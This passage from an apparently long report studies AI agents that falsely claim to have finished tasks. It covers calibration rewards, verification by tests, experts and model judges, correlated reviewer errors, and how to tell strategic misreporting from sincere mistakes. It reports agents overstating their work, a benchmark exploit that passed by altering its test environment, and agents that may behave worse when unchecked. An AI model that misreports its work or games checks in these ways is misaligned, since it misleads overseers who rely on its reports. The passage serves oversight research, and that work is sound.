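| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Under the unsafe scheme, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. But the scheme did almost no harm on two other sets, so a developer could use it for some time without noticing the problem. Tan and colleagues add that overall accuracy might even rise during training while the model gives up on the hardest questions.

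Some of the hacked answers read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. These answers don't overclaim, and an overseer would prefer them to a false report of success. But the agent leaves the task undone, as it does when a developer rewards admitting failure too heavily.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results either. Damani and colleagues' reward is the scheme with *k* set to 1. It is safe according to Tan and colleagues' proof, but Xuan and colleagues saw it halve a model's accuracy. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most, but not that training will find it. This scheme also only just meets the third condition, since right and wrong answers earn the same at zero confidence. In Tan and colleagues' own tests, another scheme that met the conditions reduced accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 53% to 33%.

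A more cautious approach is to apply the scoring rule only to the part of the output that states confidence, so the training can't directly change the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained for accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0% and its calibration error reached 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, so it had mostly learned how often it was right overall. Tracking accuracy separately for easy and hard tasks should reveal whether a model has started to give up on the hard ones, whichever reward a developer chooses.

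### Calibration on long agent tasks

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and only the final outcome shows whether it succeeded. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen agent in text-based worlds to state at every step its chance of eventually completing the task. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the training software scored every confidence statement against the outcome of the attempt it came from.

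In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent completed about a fifth of its tasks both before and after training, so it had not started giving up.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because, as Hathidara points out, much of it came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts run for many more steps than successful ones, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had a calibration error near zero.

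Some of the gain came from the agent getting better at telling attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Over the first three steps of an attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no detectable improvement in the ALFWorld agent's ability to tell them apart. The agent had learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. In a second world, TextWorld, the trained agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the whole attempt. Results from live training in a simulated online shop were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there.

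This matters a lot for closing reports, because each report describes a single attempt. Similar training might teach the 40-file agent that it rarely finishes reviewing large projects, which would help a manager decide which projects to give it. But the agent might still not recognize that it had left nine files unopened this time.

Another approach is to have a separate model estimate whether the agent succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a simple model that bases its estimate on the whole course of a run. After training on varied tasks, this model had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks from outside its training data. Because the agent isn't asked to rate its own confidence, rewarding it for sounding confident can't inflate the estimates as directly. The agent can still affect them if what it writes during the run makes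 failure look like success.

### Outcome labels

All these methods need a record of which tasks actually succeeded. When an agent acts in several steps, its confidence in each action can't replace that record. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which concerns robots, shows that some actions don't affect whether the task succeeds, so the probabilities that even an ideal agent assigns to its actions may contain no information about the outcome.

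Good labels are hard to get for the work people most want to delegate. Unit tests can show whether many coding tasks succeeded, but to label a security review, someone has to know which faults the agent missed. Developers can plant faults, as Smyth and colleagues did, or pay experts to repeat a sample of reviews. The sample can't be very small, because even if a well-calibrated agent gives 70% confidence on each of 100 reviews, the number of successes could easily fall anywhere between 61 and 79.

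If a grader accepts 80% of reviews when only 35% are sound, an agent trained on its labels will learn to state about 80% confidence, and more data won't fix this. Runs that stop before their outcome is known cause a similar problem. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that a simple way of scoring them trains the agent towards the wrong probability, unless all of them would have failed.

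The training experiments also used small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Kaddour and colleagues tested some of the leading models of the time, but they only asked for estimates and did not train the models. It is unclear whether calibration rewards would work as well on the models that companies now use for day-long jobs. Larger models may have better evidence about their own work, but they may also be better at exploiting a flawed reward.

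### A good number beside a false account

Even perfect calibration applies only to the outcome that the developer scored. Suppose an agent opens 31 files and reports, "I reviewed all 40 files and am 60% confident that I found every serious fault." If the agent does find every serious fault in 60% of such cases, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its claim to have reviewed all 40 files is still false, and the scoring rule didn't cover that claim. The modest confidence figure may also make the false claim more believable.

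Developers can reduce this problem by scoring the factual claims too. They could ask the agent for the probability that its tool results contain text from all 40 files. A program can then check the transcript to see whether they do, without an expert. This makes labels for coverage far easier to produce than labels for missed faults, and a developer could collect thousands of them from ordinary work. An agent trained on them would have reason to compare its list of files with the files it had opened. Someone else would still need to find out whether the code is safe.

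## Verifying the work independently

An overseer has five ways to check whether the code in the 40 files is safe. The table lists them in order of how much they rely on the agent, from least to most.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the final state | Low per run, once a check exists | Results that leave a record, such as a booking or a saved file | The check looks in the wrong place |
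| Running tests the agent did not write | High to write, low to run | Behaviour that the tests exercise | Tests are too narrow or too strict |
| Expert review of a sample | High per item | Anything an expert can judge, within the sample | Rare failures fall outside the sample |
| Review by another model | Low | Every run, on almost any task | The reviewer accepts plausible work |
| The agent's own review | Lowest | Every run | The original misunderstanding survives |

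### Final states and outside tests

A flight booking can be checked with a single database query, but other tasks require a search. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects a phone or computer after an agent has finished using it. Files and database records that the system reads directly count as *attested* evidence, while the agent's completion message is only *asserted*. An assertion can suggest where to look, but it can't establish success by itself.

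In tests on a simulated phone, an ordinary desktop and scientific software, the system accepted 5% to 14% of failed runs, while a model that judged the recorded observations in one pass accepted 15% to 28%. The system rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. However, it reached no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, which the study counted as rejections, so some of its low error rate comes from leaving runs undecided.

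A saved file may still contain a faulty program, so the program needs to be tested. Tests catch more faults when their author hasn't seen the agent's code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to expose.

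Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had an agent build three small services and write its own tests. They then planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The agent's tests detected 85% of the faults on average, while tests from a fresh copy of the same model detected 95%. The two sets of tests caught most faults equally often. The agent had often handled a subtle case correctly without testing it. For example, the safeguard against charging a customer twice had to keep working after the customer logged in again, but the agent's own tests never caught a planted fault that broke this rule. The extra checking used about 126,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per service.

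Fewer than 1% of the fresh copy's tests were wrong, yet its tests blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The count was initially 14 because of a bug in the researchers' test software. In one run, the agent under review correctly identified the bug, so an overseer should read an agent's objections to a failed test even when the agent's reports are unreliable.

Tests written by people have faults too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks selected as reliable still had tests that accepted wrong answers. OpenAI explains that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change.

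### Expert review of a sample

Experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. According to The Decoder, METR asked four developers who maintain three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of those that had passed the automated tests. This figure allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, which LeadDev reports the researchers estimated by slipping in work already known to be good. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do.

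Because experts are expensive, an overseer will usually show them only a sample of the agent's reports. A random sample of 30 will include at least one false report 96% of the time if one report in ten is false, but only 26% of the time if one in a hundred is. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often a common problem occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one.

People can also stop checking properly. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-session experiment in which participants paired with AI agents often ended up approving work quickly, while solo participants worked through the task directly.

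### Model reviewers and the agent's own review

A second model can review every run, but it may accept a lot of bad work. *TeamBench* assigned separate models to plan a task, carry it out and approve the result. The approving models accepted 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader failed, and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. In many cases they gave no verdict, and counting these as rejections lowers the 49.4% figure to 22.3%. Some reviewers approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the working agent's claim that it had finished.

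The agent's own review is even weaker independent evidence. Asking the agent to look for bugs can reduce its overconfidence, but the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that coding agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, although passing barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When the researchers asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, without saying who wrote it, the models were right 53% of the time.

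Undetected mistakes also damage later work. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, and a request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that followed sound work. When agents learned from an outside check only that their latest work was wrong, and had one chance to repair it, completion rose to 59%.

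Agents repaired a quarter to a half of their mistakes when the message named the failing test, compared with a tenth to a third after the bare message. But an agent that knows the test may write code that passes it without solving the problem. Sion and April compromise by showing the agent an input that fails and what went wrong, while keeping the test code hidden.

### Advani's study of false success

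*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tests whether a model judge can replace a check of the final state. Advani collected 9,876 runs, 1,730 of them failures, from tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the final database. Advani labeled a failure a false success if the closing message claimed completion, and identified such messages by their wording. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5%.

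Another 1,879 runs came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels don't depend on how they word a message.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail settings, 3% in telecom support, and 75.8% in AppWorld. They made up about 6% of all tau2-bench runs, including the successful ones. The AppWorld figure leaves out two agent designs that never recorded a failure and runs that ended without a status.

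In telecom support, the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may have kept the reports honest, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such setting and had just 15 false successes.

#### Why the judges did poorly

Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks in 295 selected tau2-bench runs. Some prompts included a checklist, some told the judge to go through the run step by step, and some left out the agent's closing message. No combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65.

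Part of the reason is that confident language raises the judges' scores. Three of them rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. But removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so wording isn't the whole explanation. Giving that judge the full task specification didn't raise its AUROC any further.

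In AppWorld, the best judge's AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges treating long sequences of actions as a sign of success. However, the score is weak evidence of whether judges can recognise failure, because every run in the test had failed and the agents had admitted it in half of them. A perfect judge of completion would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

#### The alternative detector

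Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs, using the frequency of words and word pairs for tau2-bench and the sequence of requests that the agent sent to its apps for AppWorld. On tasks outside their training data, the classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.83 for tau2-bench and 0.95 for AppWorld. The AppWorld figure again measures how well the classifiers separated false claims from admissions of failure. One typical sign of a false claim was that the agent had read a lot of data and changed nothing.

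When reviewers could inspect 10% of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The classifier's reported four- to eightfold advantage comes from this comparison, which seems unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs that the classifier ranked, but nearly half of those that the judge ranked. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found at most about a fifth of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

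Half of the classifier's flags at that 10% rate were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.7, though 50 to 100 new examples of each kind recovered much of the loss. Its verdicts also depend on what the agent writes, and ten of 50 changed when Advani had a model rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident claims.

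### Two senses of independence

A checker can be independent because it sees or notices things the agent doesn't, or because the agent can't influence its evidence. The kind of independence the overseer needs depends on why the agent overclaims.

To catch a *sincere error*, the checker needs to have different information from the agent or make different mistakes. If the agent lost track of nine files, a fresh copy of the same model might find them, provided it starts from the folder rather than the agent's report. But if the agent read a file and didn't recognise the fault in it, the copy may well miss it too, so the overseer needs a test, an expert or a model that makes different mistakes.

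Switching to another company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Sion and April also tried a verifier from another company, and its tests detected 85% of the planted faults. That was no more than the building agent's own tests detected, so changing companies didn't help, although a fresh start had. They compared only one pair of models, so the second verifier may have been less capable.

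To guard against *strategic misreporting*, the checker must also avoid relying on evidence that the agent selected, wrote or could alter. An agent that gains from approval might show a reviewer only the 31 files it opened, or write tests that it knows will pass. Keeping the agent's write-up from the reviewer helps, because Greenblatt saw such write-ups persuade reviewers of achievements that weren't real.

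Even official tests can fail this requirement. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. The benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, then accepted the output. The system in *Veritas* therefore gives the final state priority over the transcript, which an agent can fake more easily. But the final state is reliable evidence only if it shows the result itself. For example, a spreadsheet's "reviewed" column is part of the final state, but an agent can fill it in without opening a file.

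Sion and April add two organisational conditions, adapted from standards for critical software. The agent's own software should not start, configure or stop the verifier, and nobody should reward the verifier for approving the work.

### Reviewers that miss the same failures

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 40% of them. A reviewer misses 20% of the failures, so it accepts 80 bad results. The overseer adds a second reviewer with the same miss rate and accepts only work that both approve. If *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share of failures that both miss is:

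m² + r × m(1 − m)

For simplicity, the table assumes that neither reviewer rejects good work.

| Reviewers | Undetected failures | Share of accepted work that is bad |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 11.8% |
| Two, with independent misses (r = 0) | 16 | 2.6% |
| Two, with partly shared misses (r = 0.39) | 41 | 6.4% |
| Two, with identical misses (r = 1) | 80 | 11.8% |

If two reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second doubles the cost of review and catches nothing more. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is a risk when a coding model and its reviewer come from the same family and the reviewer has no outside specification to check the code against.

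The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. A standard formula converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The best single model beat the majority vote on two of three question sets and about equaled it on the third. The experiment treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the questions were debatable, so the correlation may be different for reviews of agents' work.

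Other evidence suggests that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both the agent and the reviewer with better models might therefore leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

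An overseer can measure how often two reviewers miss the same failures by giving both the same 100 known failures. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about four of the same failures. If they miss 15 of the same ones, the overseer would do better to spend the second reviewer's budget on a test or an expert.

### Work with no cheap test

Verification is weakest for tasks such as research and strategy. An overseer can't check a database to see whether an argument is sound, and the results of a business strategy may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Experts can disagree about such work, and checking it properly may take them nearly as long as doing it. This makes it tempting to rely on model reviewers, but their mistakes are also hardest to notice on these tasks.

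*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this problem in economic theory. Its author used one AI system to look for errors in claims that another had helped develop. The checking system raised false objections that a person had to sort through. When it found no error, that was some evidence for the claim but not proof, because both systems might accept the same flawed step.

An overseer can use *planted defects* to estimate how much a reviewer misses, by hiding known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds. Smyth and colleagues did much the same with the agents in OverclaimBench. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults in a research report, along with six real ones. At the same 75% detection rate, the report probably had about eight real faults, so about two remain. This estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, which they often will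 be.

A careless reviewer can look perfect if it is tested only on work without planted faults. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models files of evidence about computer networks. Both models correctly accepted all six clean files, but they also accepted all 24 altered files, each of which contained one visible defect, such as an outdated record. The study concludes that fixed rules should catch known kinds of defects, although such rules will miss any kind that nobody anticipated.

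The other partial check is to *replicate a random sample*. An overseer can't easily repeat a whole research project, but an expert can trace 30 of its citations or redo a few of its calculations. The overseer should choose the items after the agent has finished, so the agent can't take extra care over them.

There is little direct evidence for this check. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined a random sample of 30 web-browsing runs that human reviewers had already labelled, and judged that eight apparent successes were failures. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true error rate could be between about 12% and 46%, but even a 12% rate would be worth knowing about before relying on the labels.

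These checks cover only the parts of a report that have right answers, not whether a strategy is wise or a research question was worth asking. For those judgments, the overseer can do what the system in *Veritas* does and mark a requirement as unchecked when no available evidence bears on it, rather than invent a criterion.

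## What a wrong diagnosis costs and how to order the remedies

Outside checks can reveal that a review missed a fault without showing what to change in the agent that called the review complete. An overseer who misjudges why the agent overclaims will probably choose a remedy that does little, and may then measure the remedy's effect in a way that hides that it failed.

### Treating strategic misreporting as sincere error

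Suppose the 40-file agent claims full reviews because such claims earn approval, but the overseer concludes that it is overconfident. This mistake is easy to make. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of public incidents in which AI systems seemed to scheme, instructs its classifier to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. This rule keeps doubtful cases out of the study's count, but an overseer who adopted it would treat every ambiguous case as an honest mistake. The study also predicts that ordinary error will become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve.

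The overseer might begin by giving the agent more information, which doesn't help if the agent already has it. In one coding task in *DecepEval*, the instructions warned that the agent would be penalized immediately in its evaluation if it honestly reported that the code was unmodified. The agent understood the defect but overstated its progress based on limited test results. A clearer description of the defect would not have removed the agent's reason to overstate.

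Calibration training will then seem to work, because the agent states accurate probabilities wherever someone scores them. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model may only update its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. An agent with better judgement and one that has learned where accuracy is rewarded would both show a low calibration error on scored tasks.

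Finally, the overseer discounts the agent's reports according to its record. In this invented example, the agent does 100 reviews that someone checks and 100 that nobody checks, and completes 60 of each:

| | Checked reviews | Unchecked reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and reported as complete | 60 | 60 |
| Incomplete but reported as complete | 7 | 36 |
| Share of completion claims that are true | 90% | 63% |

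The overseer can see only the checked reviews, so it discounts completion claims by 10%. At that rate, about ten of the 96 completion claims in the unchecked reviews would be false, but 36 are.

A sincere agent may also do worse on unchecked work, because that work is often harder. But its errors depend on difficulty, so the overseer could discover them by checking some harder tasks. For a strategic agent, the overseer has to audit a random sample of jobs that the agent has no reason to expect anyone to check. A discount on the agent's success claims based on that sample would apply to similar jobs.

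No such sample exists for work that nobody can check. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to generalise poorly to that work, because without a grader nothing ties the model's behaviour to what its developers intend.

#### Risk assessments that rely on self-reports

The same mistake can make a risk assessment too favourable. Suppose a developer asks an agent to run 100 safety tests on a new model. The agent runs 80, finds four failures, and reports that it ran all 100. The developer records a failure rate of 4%, although the rate in the tests the agent ran was 5%. A 10% discount would raise the recorded rate only to about 4.4%.

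But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that agents were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task. If the new model would have failed ten of the 20 skipped tests, its true failure rate is 14%. Discounting the reported number still leaves the results of those 20 tests unknown.

Self-reports by people can also weaken a risk assessment. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, citing a survey of how the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample and framing were inadequate, earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It did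 not accuse the staff of misleading anyone, so the case shows the weakness of untested self-reports in general.

How much an outside reviewer can find depends on their access to the company's information. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers with only the report can test its argument, but they have few ways to discover what it leaves out.

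### Treating sincere error as strategic misreporting

Suppose the agent's best estimate is that it covered all 40 files, but the overseer decides it is lying. The overseer penalises false claims and starts looking for deceit.

The penalty for false statements may teach the agent to say less. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that listed seven places where it claimed to have added a tooltip, but one of them didn't have it. If the other six were correct, a faithful report would list those six and flag the seventh, while an over-hedged report would withdraw the whole claim. A grader that only deducts a point for each false statement gives the original report −1 and the other two 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the faithful report to the over-hedged one.

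Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluations on all three versions of the report, with the same work behind each. The task score should stay the same, and the reporting score should differ. Awarding a point for each correct statement would do this, giving the faithful report seven points, the original five and the over-hedged one none.

An agent that can't tell its good reviews from its bad ones can avoid the penalty only by weakening every claim or refusing uncertain work. Suppose it ends each of 100 reviews with "some files may need further checking", even though 60 are complete. False claims of a full review fall to zero, and the overseer records a success. But the other 40 reviews are as incomplete as before, and the overseer no longer has any sign of which to repeat.

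When an agent sincerely believes its false claim of success, a search for deceit finds nothing, which may reassure the overseer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that deception requires an agent to keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else. A sincerely mistaken agent has no such picture, so neither a lie detector nor a trained confession is likely to expose its error. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer every question honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about.

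A negative result would be weak evidence even against strategic misreporting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that whether deception is strategic depends on the model's beliefs, which a change of context can easily alter. Meanwhile, nobody gives the agent the list of nine unopened files that would have corrected its report.

#### Inferring a hostile aim

The overseer may also find a false report that looks like a cover-up. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to choose whether to trade on inside information and another to choose whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks deceitful even though the two choices are unconnected.

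Shkolnikov's test compares a falsehood that brings an advantage with one that doesn't. For the file review, the overseer would count how often the agent claims 40 files after opening 31, and how often it claims 31 after opening 40. If both errors are equally common, the agent is probably not inflating its reports for approval. If it only errs upwards, the result is ambiguous, because an agent that counts the files listed instead of the files opened would do the same. The overseer would still have to change what the agent expects to be rewarded for and see whether its reports change.

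Even when an agent's report changes in response to reward, the agent need not have a hostile aim. Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. An agent's strategy may likewise have come from its training or prompt. An overseer who misses this may withdraw a useful agent, or prepare for sabotage when the problem is a badly designed reward.

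Treating a strategic agent as sincere is probably the more dangerous mistake, because the harm appears in work that nobody checks. Treating a sincere agent as strategic mostly makes it less useful. People soon notice that the agent hedges everything, though they may not notice that it still misses the same faults.

### Mistaking a learned habit for either

An agent that overclaims out of habit may not respond to either remedy. If the overseer announces a penalty and the closing message stays the same, the overseer may conclude that the agent is defiant. If the overseer lists the unopened files and the agent still claims a full review, the overseer may wrongly conclude that the list was unclear.

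Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones from the same company. These findings would fit agents overclaiming out of habit, but a strategic agent whose grader saw only the report could behave the same way, so they don't settle the cause.

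A developer can retrain a habitual agent by holding the work fixed and rewarding the honest report:

1. *Collect finished runs.* Some should be complete reviews, so that the agent doesn't simply learn to admit gaps every time.
2. *Have the agent write several closing reports for each run.* Every report for a run then describes the same work.
3. *Score each report against the transcript.* Any difference in score comes from the report, not from the quality of the work.

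The report needs its own score, because a single score for the whole run would also reinforce a false closing sentence.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem, because all the training after pretraining pushes the model to appear finished. They also cite a study in which standard safety training removed misaligned behaviour on chat-like tests but not on agent tasks. The developer should therefore use reports on real agent work as well as chat questions about honesty.

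A company that rents the agent usually can't retrain it, but it can do without the closing paragraph. The company's software can use the transcript to fill in the number of files opened, and the agent can write only the findings.

### Choosing between the two fixes

Suppose an overseer expects 100 false reports and can afford one remedy. As an invented example, the incentive fix prevents 80% of strategic false reports and 10% of sincere ones, and the calibration fix prevents 10% and 70%. If *s* of the 100 reports are strategic and the rest are sincere, the fixes prevent:

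Incentive fix: 0.8s + 0.1(100 − s) = 10 + 0.7s

Calibration fix: 0.1s + 0.7(100 − s) = 70 − 0.6s

The two are equal when 1.3s = 60, or when about 46% of the false reports are strategic. The last column assumes that each fix removes the same share of the false reports left by the other as it would remove if used alone.

| Strategic reports out of 100 | Prevented by incentive fix | Prevented by calibration fix | Prevented by both |
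|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 58 | 75 |
| 46 | 42 | 42 | 77 |
| 60 | 52 | 34 | 78 |
| 80 | 66 | 22 | 80 |

If 60% of the reports are strategic, the incentive fix prevents 18 more false reports than the calibration fix. This calculation leaves out habitual reports, which retraining might prevent but an announcement alone might not.

#### Weighting by harm

The better remedy by this count may not prevent the most harm. Suppose again that 60 of the 100 reports are strategic, but each sincere error does three times as much harm. This could happen if the agent uses strategic reports to hide that it left files unopened, which a simple scan can detect, while its sincere reports omit serious faults that it failed to recognise.

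| | Strategic reports left | Sincere reports left | Total left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive fix | 12 | 36 | 48 | 12 + 3 × 36 = 120 |
| Calibration fix | 54 | 12 | 66 | 54 + 3 × 12 = 90 |

The calibration fix now does better, even though it leaves more false reports, and the break-even point rises to 72% strategic. If strategic reports did three times the harm instead, perhaps because they were concentrated in unchecked work, the break-even point would fall to 22%.

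There is little evidence for setting these weights. Smyth and colleagues measured how many planted defects agents missed, but they grouped the results by type of report rather than by cause. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false report after a user challenged it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes. These figures cover only false reports that users noticed, and the unnoticed ones may do more harm.

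#### When further diagnosis is worth paying for

Suppose the overseer thinks that either 30% or 60% of the false reports are strategic, and considers both equally likely. If every false report does the same harm, the choices work out as follows:

- Always using the incentive fix prevents 31 or 52 reports, for an average of 41.5.
- Always using the calibration fix prevents 52 or 34, for an average of 43.
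- Learning the true share and then choosing prevents 52 in either case.

A perfect diagnosis would therefore prevent nine more false reports per 100 than the best guess. If each false report costs the company $100, the diagnosis is worth up to $900 for every 100 false reports expected while the remedy is in use. A diagnosis that is right 80% of the time prevents 48.1 per 100 on average, which is 5.1 more than the best guess, so it is worth about $510.

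Diagnosis does not help with this choice if the whole plausible range for the strategic share falls on one side of the break-even point. An overseer who is sure the share is between 60% and 80% should just apply the incentive fix. In the earlier example, between 30 and 45 of the 80 false claims (38% to 56%) depended on expected reward. If the rest were sincere, that range would include the break-even point, and more testing could change the decision.

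If the overseer can apply both fixes, the strategic share makes little difference, because together they prevent 75 to 80 reports at every mix in the table.

### Whether diagnosis is necessary

Some overseers may reasonably prefer to skip diagnosis and spend the money on outside checks. A user who releases faulty code suffers the same loss whether the agent overclaimed strategically or by mistake. In the example, a check that catches 90% of false reports prevents more harm than either fix could, whatever the mix of causes, and overseers can use it without knowing what the agent believes.

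Such checks are also becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares the claims in real coding reports with the transcripts. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. An overseer could also choose between remedies without a diagnosis by trying each on a few hundred checked jobs and keeping whichever prevented more harm.

This is a good argument for starting with checks, but it has three limits.

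Whether it pays to check every report depends on how often reports are misleading. Suppose each check costs $30 and catches 90% of misleading reports. On easier work, where 8% of reports are misleading, the overseer pays $30,000 for 1,000 checks and catches 72, or about $417 each. On harder work, where 55% are misleading, the same money catches 495, or about $61 each. If a misleading report costs the company $100, checking everything pays only on the harder work. A remedy that makes the agent more honest could save money on the easier work.

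*Some work can't be checked well.* Greenblatt's tailored mix of prompts and reviewers resolved about 80% of one reporting problem and 50% of a related one, but it slowed the agents down and relied on his own judgement. He expects any particular check to work less well once agents optimise against it. His reviewers already seemed somewhat worse at judging projects that used periodic reviews to decide what to do next. For research or strategy, a company may have no outside check good enough to replace an honest report.

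*Checks don't predict what happens in a new setting.* Suppose a sincere agent and a strategic agent each make false claims in 5% of checked reviews. If the company stops checking, the sincere agent's rate stays near 5%, while the strategic agent's may rise to 40%. A trial of both remedies on checked jobs has the same weakness, because the strategic agent will behave well in the trial. Someone deciding whether to reduce the checks, move an agent to another job or trust it with work that can't be verified therefore needs to know why it overclaimed.

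The cause also determines which kind of independence a check needs, so an overseer who doesn't know the cause would have to provide both kinds.

### The order of remedies

An overseer can begin without a diagnosis and add more expensive steps as the evidence requires:

1. *Limit the harm.* Software adds the number of opened files to each report, and someone independently checks the results behind important decisions. Yang and colleagues recommend routine checks whose depth depends on the decision. They describe an agent that said a new fix was already in a set of changes, although the project had accepted those changes more than an hour before the fix existed. Such a claim deserves a check before release, while a harmless counting error may not. If misleading reports turn out to be rare and cheap, the overseer can stop here.
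2. *Show the agent what it left out.* Just before the report, the software lists the unopened files. If false claims nearly disappear, the overseer should keep the list and skip to step 5. If they persist, the agent is probably not just missing information.
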